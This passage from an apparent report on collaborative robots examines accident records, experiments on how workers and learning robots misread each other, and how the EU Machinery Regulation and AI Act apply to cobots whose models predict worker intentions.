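The case also shows why press reports are a poor basis for counting cobot accidents. *Worker Is Crushed by a Robot That Mistook Him for a Box* (Small, 2023) says the plant used cobots, but police described a simple machine that moves boxes onto pallets.

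Training doesn't reliably prevent such accidents. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US research agency for workplace safety, describes the death of a die-casting operator with 15 years of experience. Three weeks after he finished a robotics course, the back end of a robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. Layne reports that the operator had entered the cell without shutting off the power. It is not known why he went in or what he expected the robot to do.

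A mistaken expectation is clearer in a story from Tesla's Texas factory, but the evidence is weaker. Fortune (2023) repeats a report by The Information, based on two unnamed witnesses, that an engineer began working on three robots in 2021 without realising that one was still on. The robot reportedly pinned him against a surface and drew blood. Tesla told the county about a cut caused by a robot, but that doesn't confirm what the engineer believed.

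Accidental commands can also injure workers. Schoonover and colleagues describe a worker who was moving the power cable of a demolition robot when the remote control at his waist bumped against the machine. The robot moved and crushed him against a wall, severely injuring him. Similarly, a worker who stumbles against a cobot that learns from pushes could accidentally change what it does next.

### What the records leave out

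Injury counts mean little without the number of hours that people spent near robots. Suppose 100,000 cobots each run for 2,000 hours a year, or 200 million hours. A safety function that meets PL d would then fail dangerously between 20 and 200 times a year across all of them. To check whether real cells match that rate, researchers would need a reliable count of cobot accidents and the hours over which they occurred, but the four studies provide neither.

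Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. But they had no reliable employee counts for calculating rates, so a drop in the number of people working near robots could also explain some of the fall. Lee and colleagues repeat an estimate that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but such a comparison needs to account for the number of robots in each country.

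Less serious contact mostly goes unrecorded. According to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), the severe injury reports cover only hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye, and the federal system covers about half of US workers. Compensation claims also cover less severe injuries, but some workers don't file them because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

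Under power and force limiting, an arm could touch a worker every day without producing an entry in any of these datasets. Prediction errors are even less likely to appear in them. A model at the gearbox bench might wrongly predict twice a shift that the worker is leaving, or about 500 times a year. If the safety layer stops the arm each time, the injury record will be the same as if the model had made no errors.

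The coding systems don't help much with the injuries that do get reported. Schoonover and colleagues point out that robot injuries have no standard classification codes, so researchers rely on keywords. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment*, which presents a 2020 draft of the US coding system, lists codes for the nature of the injury, the body part, the event and its source. It also adds the worker's activity and location, which the bureau planned to use only for deaths. The draft has no separate field for a machine's software or operating mode.

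OSHA has since applied standard codes to its injury narratives for the first time, starting with 2023 data, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). The codes should make similar accidents easier to find, but they can't supply details missing from the narratives.

### Fields that would reveal a wrong inference

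Suppose the robot at the gearbox bench predicts that the worker will turn left for the torque wrench, and its arm hits the worker as they reach right for a falling retaining ring. The accident would probably be reported as a robot arm striking an employee who was reaching for a part. An investigator using the Korean categories might well file it under "excessive action or movement", which would attribute the robot's wrong prediction to the worker in the statistics.

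Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, which would at least help to identify cobots. Finding a wrong inference would take more:

| Extra field | What it could show in this accident |
| --- | --- |
| Robot model, tool and type of application | Whether this was a collaborative application |
| Operating mode | Whether the arm was running, paused, in manual mode or off |
| Model version and last parameter change | Whether the robot still behaved as it did when tested |
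| Predictions and probabilities, with times | The robot expected a turn to the left |
| Measured positions and speeds | The worker's hand was moving right, towards the arm |
| Limits in force and the safety layer's response | Whether the prediction had raised the speed or reduced the required distance |
| The worker's own expectation | Whether they thought the arm would wait |

Comparing the robot's predictions with the measured positions would show that the robot was wrong. To find out whether the error caused the injury, an investigator would also need the limits in force, so they could recalculate the protective separation distance using the fixed walking speed of 1.6 m/s and check whether the arm would have stopped in time. If so, the prediction was at fault; otherwise, the cell had a problem unrelated to reading intentions.

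The worker's expectation is the hardest field to fill in, because memory is unreliable after an injury and the worker may worry about being blamed. Researchers can ask about expectations much more easily in laboratory experiments, where they also know exactly what the robot was about to do.

The controller would have to record the other data automatically. A recording of the ten seconds before each contact would cover the prediction, the arm's reaction and braking, and some of the worker's earlier movement. All the devices need the same clock, because a timing error of even 0.1 s could make a late prediction look like an early one.

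A robot that learns online may also have overwritten the model that made the mistake by the time an investigator arrives. A worker who has just been hit will probably shove the arm away, and a robot that learns from pushes will treat the shove as a correction. The controller should therefore save a copy of the parameters before every update, or at least keep enough data to reconstruct them.

If the controller also saved the same log after every protective stop, along with the total hours of operation, a company could use it to count near misses. The company could then find out, before anyone got hurt, that its model's predictions about workers are wrong mostly on the night shift, or mostly while they are clearing jams. But the log would also record in detail how each person moves at work, and workers might reasonably want to know whether a manager could use it to judge their speed.

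## Experiments on workers and robots that misread each other

A robot can wrongly predict that a worker will turn left when the worker is about to reach right, and a worker can wrongly expect the arm to wait when it is about to move. The robot's logs don't record the worker's errors, and the robot can cause them even when all its own predictions are correct.

Online learning could do this at the gearbox bench. For several weeks, the robot has waited 2 s after the worker seats the bearing before it starts to bring the shaft. The arm then takes about 1 s to reach the slow zone above the bench and 0.6 s to descend the last 5 cm, so the shaft arrives after 3.6 s. The worker has learned this timing and uses the pause to wipe the housing, taking their hand away after 2.5 s. The evening shift works faster and keeps pulling the arm in early, so the robot cuts its wait to 0.8 s. The next morning,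 the shaft arrives after 2.4 s, while the first worker's fingers are still on the housing.

The robot correctly predicted that the worker would want the shaft next, and the slow descent keeps the force within the limit for a trapped hand. But the worker may jerk the hand away and hit a fixture or a tool. A new colleague with no habit to rely on would probably have watched the arm and kept clear.

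One error can lead to the other. Coroiu and colleagues point out that people respond to a robot that adapts to them, so the behaviour it learns from keeps shifting. After a fright, the worker may reach for parts more cautiously. In *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, people who had little trust in the robot moved their hands more slowly and gripped harder during handovers. A model trained on quick, confident reaches could misclassify a slow one as a change of mind.

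Guessing at intentions can also make a robot's behavior harder to understand. In the trial of *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, a participant thought the robot was trying to avoid collisions and cooperate at the same time. A participant said they "felt relatively safe because the robot wasn't moving on its own" in the mode where people guided the arm throughout.

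### Legible and predictable motion

A robot can reduce misjudgements by moving in a way that reveals its goal. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared three kinds of motion. Functional motion only has to reach the goal without collisions. Predictable motion matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect, which is usually an efficient path. Legible motion lets a person who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

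To plan legible motion, the robot applies Bayesian goal inference to its own movements. It calculates how probable each goal would seem to someone watching, then picks the path that makes its true goal seem most probable, with extra weight on the early part of the movement.

At the gearbox bench, two delivery points might be 20 cm apart and 60 cm in front of the arm. When the arm is a third of the way along a straight path to the right-hand point, the detour formula used for the bins (with β at 10 per metre) gives that point a probability of only 54%. If the arm has swung about 9 cm further to the right by then, the probability rises to 64%, and the whole path is about 2.5 cm longer.

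Dragan and colleagues tested the three kinds of motion on 18 local volunteers, five of whom had a technical background. A two-armed robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup and fetch the matching tea ingredients. The comparison used an order in which the possible cups stood close together.

Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. But the total time for the order did not fall significantly, because some participants looked back at the arm to check their guess. Functional motion did worst, though the team had deliberately chosen the most misleading functional paths.

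Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, although it was less direct. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched the movements without having to guess the goal, and about 70% of the time they chose the direct path as the one they had expected. People apparently come to believe that they expected whichever motion was easy to work with. Workers who are asked afterwards whether a robot's change of behaviour surprised them may therefore give misleading answers.

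When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage. Dragan and colleagues suggest that even functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory tasks with separate, known roles. A worker who always receives the shaft after the bearing doesn't need the arm's motion to show which part is coming. Legible motion becomes useful again when the robot chooses the next part or changes the delivery point, but the integrator has to include space for its wider swing in the arm's permitted area.

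### When the arm surprises people

A robot arm can startle people at speeds that would not hurt them. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, filmed 29 people answering a quiz on a tablet while a Franka arm moved nearby. Occasionally the arm approached the tablet and stopped within 25 cm of it. Two coders searched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as jerking shoulders, ducking and freezing.

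These signs were most frequent at the first approach, which participants did not expect. The team excluded that approach and used the later ones to calculate a speed limit meant to keep such reactions to 15% of approaches. The limit falls from about 0.41 m/s at a distance of 25 cm to 0.03 m/s at the tablet's edge. At 25 cm, it is 30% below the example cell's limit for contact with the chest.

In a test with 11 other people, participants reacted to at most 13% of approaches that stopped 10 cm or more from the tablet. At 5 cm, one coder counted reactions in 14% of approaches and the other in 19%. At the closest point, about 4 cm from participants' fingertips, the counts were 25% and 50%, even though the arm was barely moving. Kirschner and colleagues report success at five of the six distances, but this depends on accepting the lower count at 5 cm. The excluded first approach is also the one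 most like an encounter with a robot whose behavior has changed overnight, so the limit may be too high for that case.

Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025), in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, recruited people more like the intended users. All 56 had worked in manufacturing, warehouses or stockrooms, for an average of three years, but only nine had experience with robots. In a virtual reality room, they picked up blue objects while a simulated robot arm reached across their path for red ones.

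As the arm sped up from 60 to 180 degrees a second, average surprise rose from 1.19 to 1.65 on a six-point scale, and fear from 1.18 to 1.67. The workload score rose by 24%, and two thirds of that increase came from time pressure. Frustration was highest at the slowest speed. The arm's speed did not significantly affect task time or hand speed, so a manager who looked only at cycle times would not notice the extra strain.

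### Showing the robot's next move

A cobot can use a display to signal a movement before it begins, and the EU's machinery law includes a duty to communicate planned actions. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, tested such signals in two experiments with 42 people each, mostly students. A Sawyer cobot moved its arm to one of six coloured squares. One second before each movement, its screen showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or no signal. Participants had to select the target on a tablet as fast as they could, and answering quickly left them more time for a memory task.

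After 18 correct movements, the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square twice in a row.

| | Eyes | Arrows | No signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to predict the target, first experiment | 3.71 s | 4.08 s | 4.36 s |
| Average time to predict the target, second experiment | 3.58 s | 3.80 s | 4.15 s |
| Trust before the wrong signals (1 to 5), first experiment | 3.75 | 4.14 | 3.75 |
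| Trust after the block with the wrong signals | 2.36 | 3.18 | 3.89 |
| Trust after 12 more correct movements | 3.39 | 3.93 | 3.96 |

The eyes saved about 0.6 s. An arm moving at 0.58 m/s covers 0.35 m in that time, so a correct signal could help a worker get out of the way. Arrows helped less. Before the errors, they were significantly better than no signal only when the researchers pooled both experiments.

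After the wrong signals, people shown eyes or arrows slowed down. For the next six movements, they were no longer significantly faster than people shown no signal, but they mostly recovered in the following block. When asked at the end, 9 of the 56 people who had seen wrong signals did not identify the mismatch.

The analysis compares movements before and after the errors, so it doesn't show how long people looked at the wrong square while the arm moved toward another. That delay could injure someone at a bench, but it had no physical consequences in these experiments because two tables separated the participants from the robot.

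A correct signal also gives people a reason to watch the screen. Participants who looked at it more often predicted the target faster, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.62 between number of looks and prediction time. A worker who relies on the screen may react late if it is wrong. The screen should therefore show the command the arm is about to carry out, once the safety layer has checked it, instead of an earlier plan from the learning software.

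There is little evidence about workload. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, the forerunner of these experiments, found that signals made no systematic difference to workload, but many participants said they hadn't actively used them. At a real workbench, workers would have to look at a screen as well as their work while both hands are busy.

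Showing everywhere the arm could go is less informative. *ReachVox* (2025) describes a virtual reality display of the arm's reach. Four participants said it helped them understand the robot's movements, but their trust in its motion did not change significantly. At the gearbox bench, the arm can reach most of the work area, so workers would learn little about the next delivery from such a display.

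A robot could also show what it predicts the worker will do. Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, cite a study in which pedestrians felt more in control when a delivery robot showed its own path, and less in control when it showed the path it predicted for them. Cobots face a trade-off here, because showing the prediction might reduce a worker's sense of control but would also let the worker see when it is wrong.

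### Trust after mistakes

Glawe and colleagues also ran an experiment with 39 people, 92% of whom did not work in production. In a virtual warehouse, participants pulled a lever to have a cobot fetch a package. In some tasks its gripper failed, and in others the arm knocked over a shelf. A screen then either explained the failure and the next steps or gave no explanation.

In Glawe and colleagues' experiment, trust averaged 4.0 on a six-point scale after tasks without a failure. After a mild failure, in the gripper, it averaged 2.8 without an explanation and 2.9 with one. After a severe failure, a collision with the shelf, it averaged 2.4 without an explanation and 2.8 with one. Explanations therefore restored only about a tenth of the lost trust after the mild failure and a quarter after the severe one, a small effect given that the paper's title calls communication "key". Participants'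 sense of autonomy followed a similar pattern.

In a larger experiment described by the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these strategies fully restored trust after three mistakes.

Restoring trust isn't always desirable. If an arm has knocked over a shelf and nobody has fixed the cause, a worker is right to keep away from it. An explanation is useful when it tells the worker something they can act on, such as that the robot now delivers 1.2 s earlier than it did yesterday.

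Workers may also dislike a robot that predicts their needs well. Glawe and colleagues cite a survey of 530 blue-collar workers in which cobots that helped only when needed preserved workers' sense of autonomy, while those that always or never helped did worst. A robot that brings every part before the worker asks is close to one that always helps.

### Whether people grow careless beside a robot that yields

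In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people completed a painting task seven times with each of four systems. They ranked the systems that adapted where the robot moved above the others, and said that with these systems the robot got in their way less and the team worked more fluently.

A worker who has seen the arm yield many times may stand closer to it or watch it less. A direct test would track how close people stand to the arm and how often they look at it over weeks of work beside a robot that nearly always yields. Shorter experiments provide only indirect evidence.

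Some of the evidence suggests that people become careless around robots. Over 27 trials with the simulated arm, Haney and colleagues found that fear and surprise fell, trust rose and people moved their hands faster. Practice at the task could explain the extra speed, but faster movements still leave the robot less time to react. In the tea experiment, most people kept working beside an arm that moved erratically, and Dragan and colleagues suspect that being in a laboratory made participants trust it too much.

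In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people trusted an attentive robot even when it performed poorly and hindered them, and followed its wrong recommendations. Some described it as "just like me". An arm that moves aside whenever someone reaches could also seem attentive, although following bad advice in a mental task is quite different from leaning under a moving arm.

Other results suggest that people stay alert. Just two wrong signals lowered trust by more than a point among those who saw the eyes, and slowed their next responses. Participants in the tea experiment double-checked even when the robot's motion was clear. People still flinched at an arm creeping towards their fingers, even after several earlier approaches.

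These reassuring results share a weakness. People met an error or a close approach within minutes, while a worker beside a reliable robot may go weeks without one. Trust also largely recovered after 12 correct movements, or just over two minutes, although nobody had repaired anything. Workers therefore seem likely to become careless in a cell where errors are rare, and an integrator shouldn't count on their caution as a safeguard.

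### Slower changes and better training

A company could limit how fast a robot's behavior changes. At the gearbox bench, a cap of 0.05 s per shift would spread the 1.2 s cut in waiting time over 24 shifts. The worker's hand originally left the housing 1.1 s before the shaft arrived, so this margin would last about 22 shifts. The cap works if the worker's rhythm adjusts along with the robot's, but if each step is too small for the worker to notice, it only delays contact between the hand and the shaft by a month.

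A single, announced change at the start of a shift may be safer, because the worker has a reason to watch the next few deliveries. Better still, the robot could store separate timings for each worker and load them when they log in, so the evening shift's impatience wouldn't affect the morning shift. An experiment could compare these options by measuring how often people's hands are still in the delivery area when the part arrives.

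Even brief instruction may help. In the earlier study that the robot-eyes experiments built on, nobody explicitly told participants that the signals predicted the arm's movements, and the signals did not speed up their predictions. In the 2026 experiments, participants first got an explanation and a demonstration, and their predictions became faster. However, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch also made the signals clearer, so the improvement can't be attributed to instruction alone.

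Training teaches workers how a robot behaves today, so it can go out of date if the robot keeps learning. After an update, a worker who has memorised that the arm waits for 2 s is worse off than one who has learned to look before reaching in. Workers would need refresher training whenever the robot's behaviour changed, which is another reason to change it in a few announced steps.

### From one session to months on a line

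The experiments are short, and few of the participants resemble the people who would use these robots.

| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Exposure per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dragan and colleagues | 18 local volunteers | Real robot | 16 tea orders, including practice |
| Kirschner and colleagues, main experiment | 29 adults aged 34 on average | Real arm | About 12 approaches |
| Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch | 84, mostly students | Real arm, out of reach | 38 movements in 7 minutes |
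| Glawe and colleagues | 39, mostly without production experience | Virtual reality | 6 tasks after 2 practice runs |
| Haney and colleagues | 56 with industrial or stockroom experience | Virtual reality | 27 trials |

Researchers can knock over a shelf in virtual reality without hurting anyone, but participants know they are safe. Haney and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the arm couldn't hit them may have affected participants' ratings. People may also base their trust on different things in virtual reality. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people in a real room based their trust on the robots' physical presence and on watching them, while people in the virtual version based it on the reliability of the robots' alerts.

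Short sessions also make people look more regular than they are. In *COOPERA* (2025), a study of home-assistance robots, participants in a brief session followed their typical routines from memory, but recordings of a whole day showed more variation. The robot could therefore learn their preferences faster in the session than it probably would in daily life. Similarly, an hour-long trial at the gearbox bench may miss how the worker moves when tired, late or distracted by a jammed part.

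Such experiments provide good evidence about immediate reactions, such as being startled by an unexpected approach or slowed down by a wrong signal, but little evidence about habits that form over months. A worker who receives 200 parts a shift for 220 shifts a year gets 44,000 deliveries a year. If the robot does something unexpected once in 10,000 deliveries, that worker will experience it about four times a year. The 84 people in the robot-eyes experiments saw about 3,200 movements in total, so an event that rare would probably not have occurred.

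## European law on machines that learn

The European Union has already made rules for machines that learn, though there is little evidence on how workers get used to a learning robot over months. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and binds companies directly, without the need for national laws.

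The integrator of the gearbox cell is the manufacturer under this law because it turns an arm, a gripper and a program into a machine for a specific application. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer. Manufacturers must assess the risks, meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, declare that the machine conforms and attach the CE marking. The Regulation exempts machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, so it will cover many experimental learning robots only when someone wants to sell them or use them in production.

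### What a machine may learn

The main rules on learning are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which covers control systems. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase", if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The robot may still learn, even from a worker's push, as long as nothing it can learn would create a hazard.

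Section 1.2.1 adds three rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Safety software must allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions, and someone must keep the data for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

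At the gearbox bench, the safety layer could enforce a permitted space with a small delivery zone inside it, which would largely meet the first rule. But a movement space doesn't limit the arm's speed or determine which end of the shaft points forwards, so the integrator has to rely on the general ban on hazardous changes for both.

The recording rule would supply some of the data that accident reports lack, such as what the model predicted and which limits were in force. But it covers only safety software, so a planner that only chooses the next part could mispredict repeatedly without leaving a record. The recordings serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority. On a plain reading, that should stop a production manager from using them to time workers.

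A separate rule requires a log of uploaded safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. It is unclear whether parameters that a robot has learned by itself count as an uploaded version.

The risk assessment must also include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. An integrator who sells a robot that learns from being pushed must therefore assess more than the paths it follows on the first day, a duty that enforced bounds make manageable.

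### Duties towards the worker

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and communicate its planned actions comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why".

Telling workers "why" goes further than the eyes and arrows that Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch tested, which showed only where the arm would go. At the gearbox bench, a screen could show that the robot is bringing the shaft because it has registered the bearing as seated. A worker who had only put the bearing down for a moment would then see the mistake before the arm arrived.

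Two other principles in the same section may affect a learning robot just as much. Manufacturers have to avoid a work rate determined by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. If the robot cuts its wait from 2 s to 0.8 s because the evening shift is impatient, the morning shift has to work at a pace the machine has set. If the morning shift then has to keep watching the arm closely in case its timing changes again, the cell also has a problem under the second principle.

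Section 1.3.7, on moving parts, requires manufacturers to prevent hazardous contact and psychological stress caused by interacting with the machine. The preventive measures must suit both people who share a space with the machine without directly collaborating and people who interact with it. The wording concerns contact that leads to a hazardous situation, so it doesn't appear to rule out the gentle contact that power and force limiting allows.

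The Regulation gives no figure for acceptable stress. The speed limit that Kirschner and colleagues derived from startle reactions is a possible starting point, but it comes from a few dozen people in a laboratory. Where the state of the art makes it impossible to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, a procedure called internal production control. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. The European Parliament describes third-party assessment as compulsory for the six categories in Part A. The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. For the categories in Part B, manufacturers may assess their own machines only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.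 European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request.

Industrial robots are on neither list, but two categories in Part A refer to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 5 covers safety components with such behaviour that ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machinery whose embedded systems of this kind have not been sold separately. In that case the notified body has to examine only those systems, not the gripper or the rest of the cell.

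A safety function, in the Regulation's definition, serves a protective measure against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A safety component is a physical or digital part, including software, that meets four conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Its maker sells it independently.
- Its failure endangers people.
- The machine could work without it, or with a normal component in its place.

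This determines who needs an assessment by the notified body. A firm that sells a predictor as a separate safety component, as Algorized might for a KUKA arm, needs it under point 5. An integrator that trains the predictor and builds it into the cell needs it under point 6.

The notified body can follow one of three routes. It can examine a type, after which the maker checks that production matches it; approve the maker's whole quality system; or verify a single machine. A supplier with hundreds of identical frozen models would probably choose the first route, and an integrator with a single cell would probably choose the third.

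### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only models that keep learning in use. On a broad reading, it also covers frozen models, because machine learning produced their behaviour before the sale. Nearly all the learned models in use today are frozen, so the broad reading would cover far more products.

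The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the broad view, arguing that the Regulation applies based on a system's capability, regardless of when it learned. It also argues that a frozen neural network can be as unpredictable as one that is still learning. Its examples include pre-trained classification networks and frozen reinforcement learning policies. The point about unpredictability is sound, and the difficulty of certifying a frozen predictor supports it, but the legal argument is weaker. Intertek refers to research and expert interpretations without naming any, and it sells compliance services, so it would gain from a wider duty to get products assessed.

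The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen model doesn't evolve, and its developers trained it, so "self-evolving" is an odd description. Points 5 and 6 also mention machine learning separately, and "self-evolving" would add nothing if it applied to every machine-learned model. The rule on risk assessment refers to an evolution during the machine's lifecycle that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale, which suggests that the evolution happens after the sale.

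Section 1.2.1 provides a better argument for the broad reading than Intertek's. That section already prohibits a machine from learning changes to its safety settings that could be hazardous. If points 5 and 6 covered only safety functions that learn in use, they would apply to very few products that anyone could lawfully sell, such as a system that may learn to stop the arm earlier but never later. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have created two of the six strictest categories for so few products.

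The criteria for adding a category to Part A support the same conclusion. Besides a serious potential risk, one sufficient reason is a lack of harmonised standards, and another is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. Both apply to frozen predictors. But these criteria describe what should be on the list, and the European Commission can explicitly add frozen models if it wants to.

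No official guidance settles the dispute yet. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a group of experts is drafting a guide for the Commission, and one of the group's five subgroups covers safety functions that use AI. On 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters, on protection against corruption, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI.

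Even a finished chapter of the guide would not bind anyone. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a dispute over whether the Regulation makes seat belts compulsory, in which member states warned that the guide could offer an interpretation but courts would follow the legal text. The same would apply to any interpretation of "self-evolving" in the guide.

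A court could adopt either reading, since the narrow one fits the wording better and the broad one fits the purpose better. An integrator whose frozen model can bring the arm closer to people would be wise to plan for the broad reading. An unnecessary assessment adds fees and months of delay, but if the integrator skips a compulsory one, the cell carries its CE marking unlawfully.

### The AI Act and the meaning of "safety component"

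The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to apply directly and in full to high-risk AI in machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, under which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The new regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

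The European Commission must now add the missing requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. These acts have to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reporting would be valuable for cobots because nobody currently collects reliable data on accidents caused by wrong predictions.

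Lawmakers explain in recital 42 that the two laws might overlap and that the specific nature of machinery justifies a simpler framework for the sector. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, the practical benefit is that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine. EUROGIP adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

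For about a year and a half after January 2027, machine builders will have the general requirements of Annex III but no detailed ones for AI. This gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to August 2028. But the move to Section B makes the end of the gap less certain. Under Section A, the requirements would have taken effect automatically in August 2028. Now the Commission has to adopt the acts in time, and Parliament or the Council can object to them.

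The omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component, because lawmakers thought the old one was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Under Recital 7, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. It has no safety function if it is intended solely for "user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience" or quality control unrelated to safety.

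Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the article is wider than the recital suggests. The article covers either a component that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A convenience function can meet the second condition whatever its provider intended.

Suppose a model at the gearbox bench chooses how the gripper turns the shaft, and the supplier sells it as a convenience that makes the part easier for workers to grasp. The safety layer checks the arm's speed and position but not which way the shaft points. One day the model turns the shaft so that a narrow edge is in front, and it hits a worker's hand with a force within the limit but a pressure above it. The model has no safety function under the test in recital 7, but it is a safety component under the wording of the article because its failure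 can injure someone.

The Machinery Regulation would treat the same model differently, because its definition of a safety component requires all the conditions to hold at once. Nobody designed the model to protect people, so it isn't a safety component and doesn't need a notified body. The integrator still has to find the hazard and deal with it, for example with a gripper that can hold the shaft in only one way. In this case the law relies entirely on the quality of the integrator's risk assessment.

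The AI Act's wider definition may not help much either. As adopted in 2024, the Act classed a safety component as high-risk only if the product also required third-party assessment. If that condition still applies, the outcome of the dispute over "self-evolving" will also determine whether many frozen predictors have to meet the new AI requirements.

### The objection from the workers' side

EUROGIP refers readers to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) position on the omnibus. The texts of the laws give unions a concrete reason to object to the move. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The few articles that still apply to machinery under Section B do not include that duty, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it.

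The Commission could hardly use Annex III of the Machinery Regulation to restore the employer's duty to inform workers, because that annex regulates how manufacturers design machines. At the gearbox bench, the robot would have to show the worker its next move, but neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act would require the employer to tell the worker that a model is predicting the worker's moves. National rules on consulting workers may fill the gap in some countries.

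The omnibus obliges the Commission to ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. This constrains the requirements for machines but doesn't create duties for employers.

### Three versions of the gearbox cell

The rules have very different effects depending on what the inference controls.

| What the model does | Is it a safety function? | Who assesses it on the narrow reading | Who assesses it on the broad reading |
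| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the next part, behind enforced limits | No | Integrator | Integrator |
| Shortens the safety distance, frozen | Yes | Integrator, if built into the cell | Notified body |
| Shortens the safety distance and keeps learning when to do so | Yes | Notified body | Notified body |

In the first version, the integrator may assess the whole cell without outside help, even if the model learns online. But the makers of any safety controller or safety scanner that the integrator buys need either suitable harmonised standards or a notified body, because Part B covers logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people.

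A time-saving function can also become a safety function without anyone planning it. The Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart after a stop without a person's intervention, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A prediction that the worker has finished may be used to time the restart if the safety layer confirms that the worker is clear of the arm. But if the restart depends on the prediction alone, only the model protects a worker who is still clearing a jammed bearing, so it is performing a safety function even if the supplier doesn't call it one.

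In the second version, the model reduces the required distance from 1.04 to 0.40 m when it predicts that the worker is leaving. This distance is the protective measure, and a wrong prediction can cause a collision. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a function that sets this distance is a safety function, even if a supplier describes it as performance optimisation.

Under the narrow reading, no outsider has to check the frozen model if the integrator builds it into the cell. If a supplier sells the same model separately as a device for detecting people, it falls under Part B and needs assessment by a notified body until a harmonised standard covers everything relevant, which could take years for learned predictors. The worker faces the same risk in both cases, which is another reason to prefer the broad reading or for the Commission to clarify the list.

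The third version needs a notified body on either reading, but section 1.2.1 is the bigger obstacle. It prohibits changes to safety settings during the learning phase that could lead to a collision, and a model that keeps learning when to shorten the distance makes such changes. The integrator could set a minimum for the learned distance, but the only minimum that doesn't require trusting the model is the cell's original 1.04 m, at which the arm gains no speed. Unless someone can prove that every possible update is safe, this version can't lawfully go on the market.

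### Whether ISO 10218:2025 is enough

A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal under the law in question.

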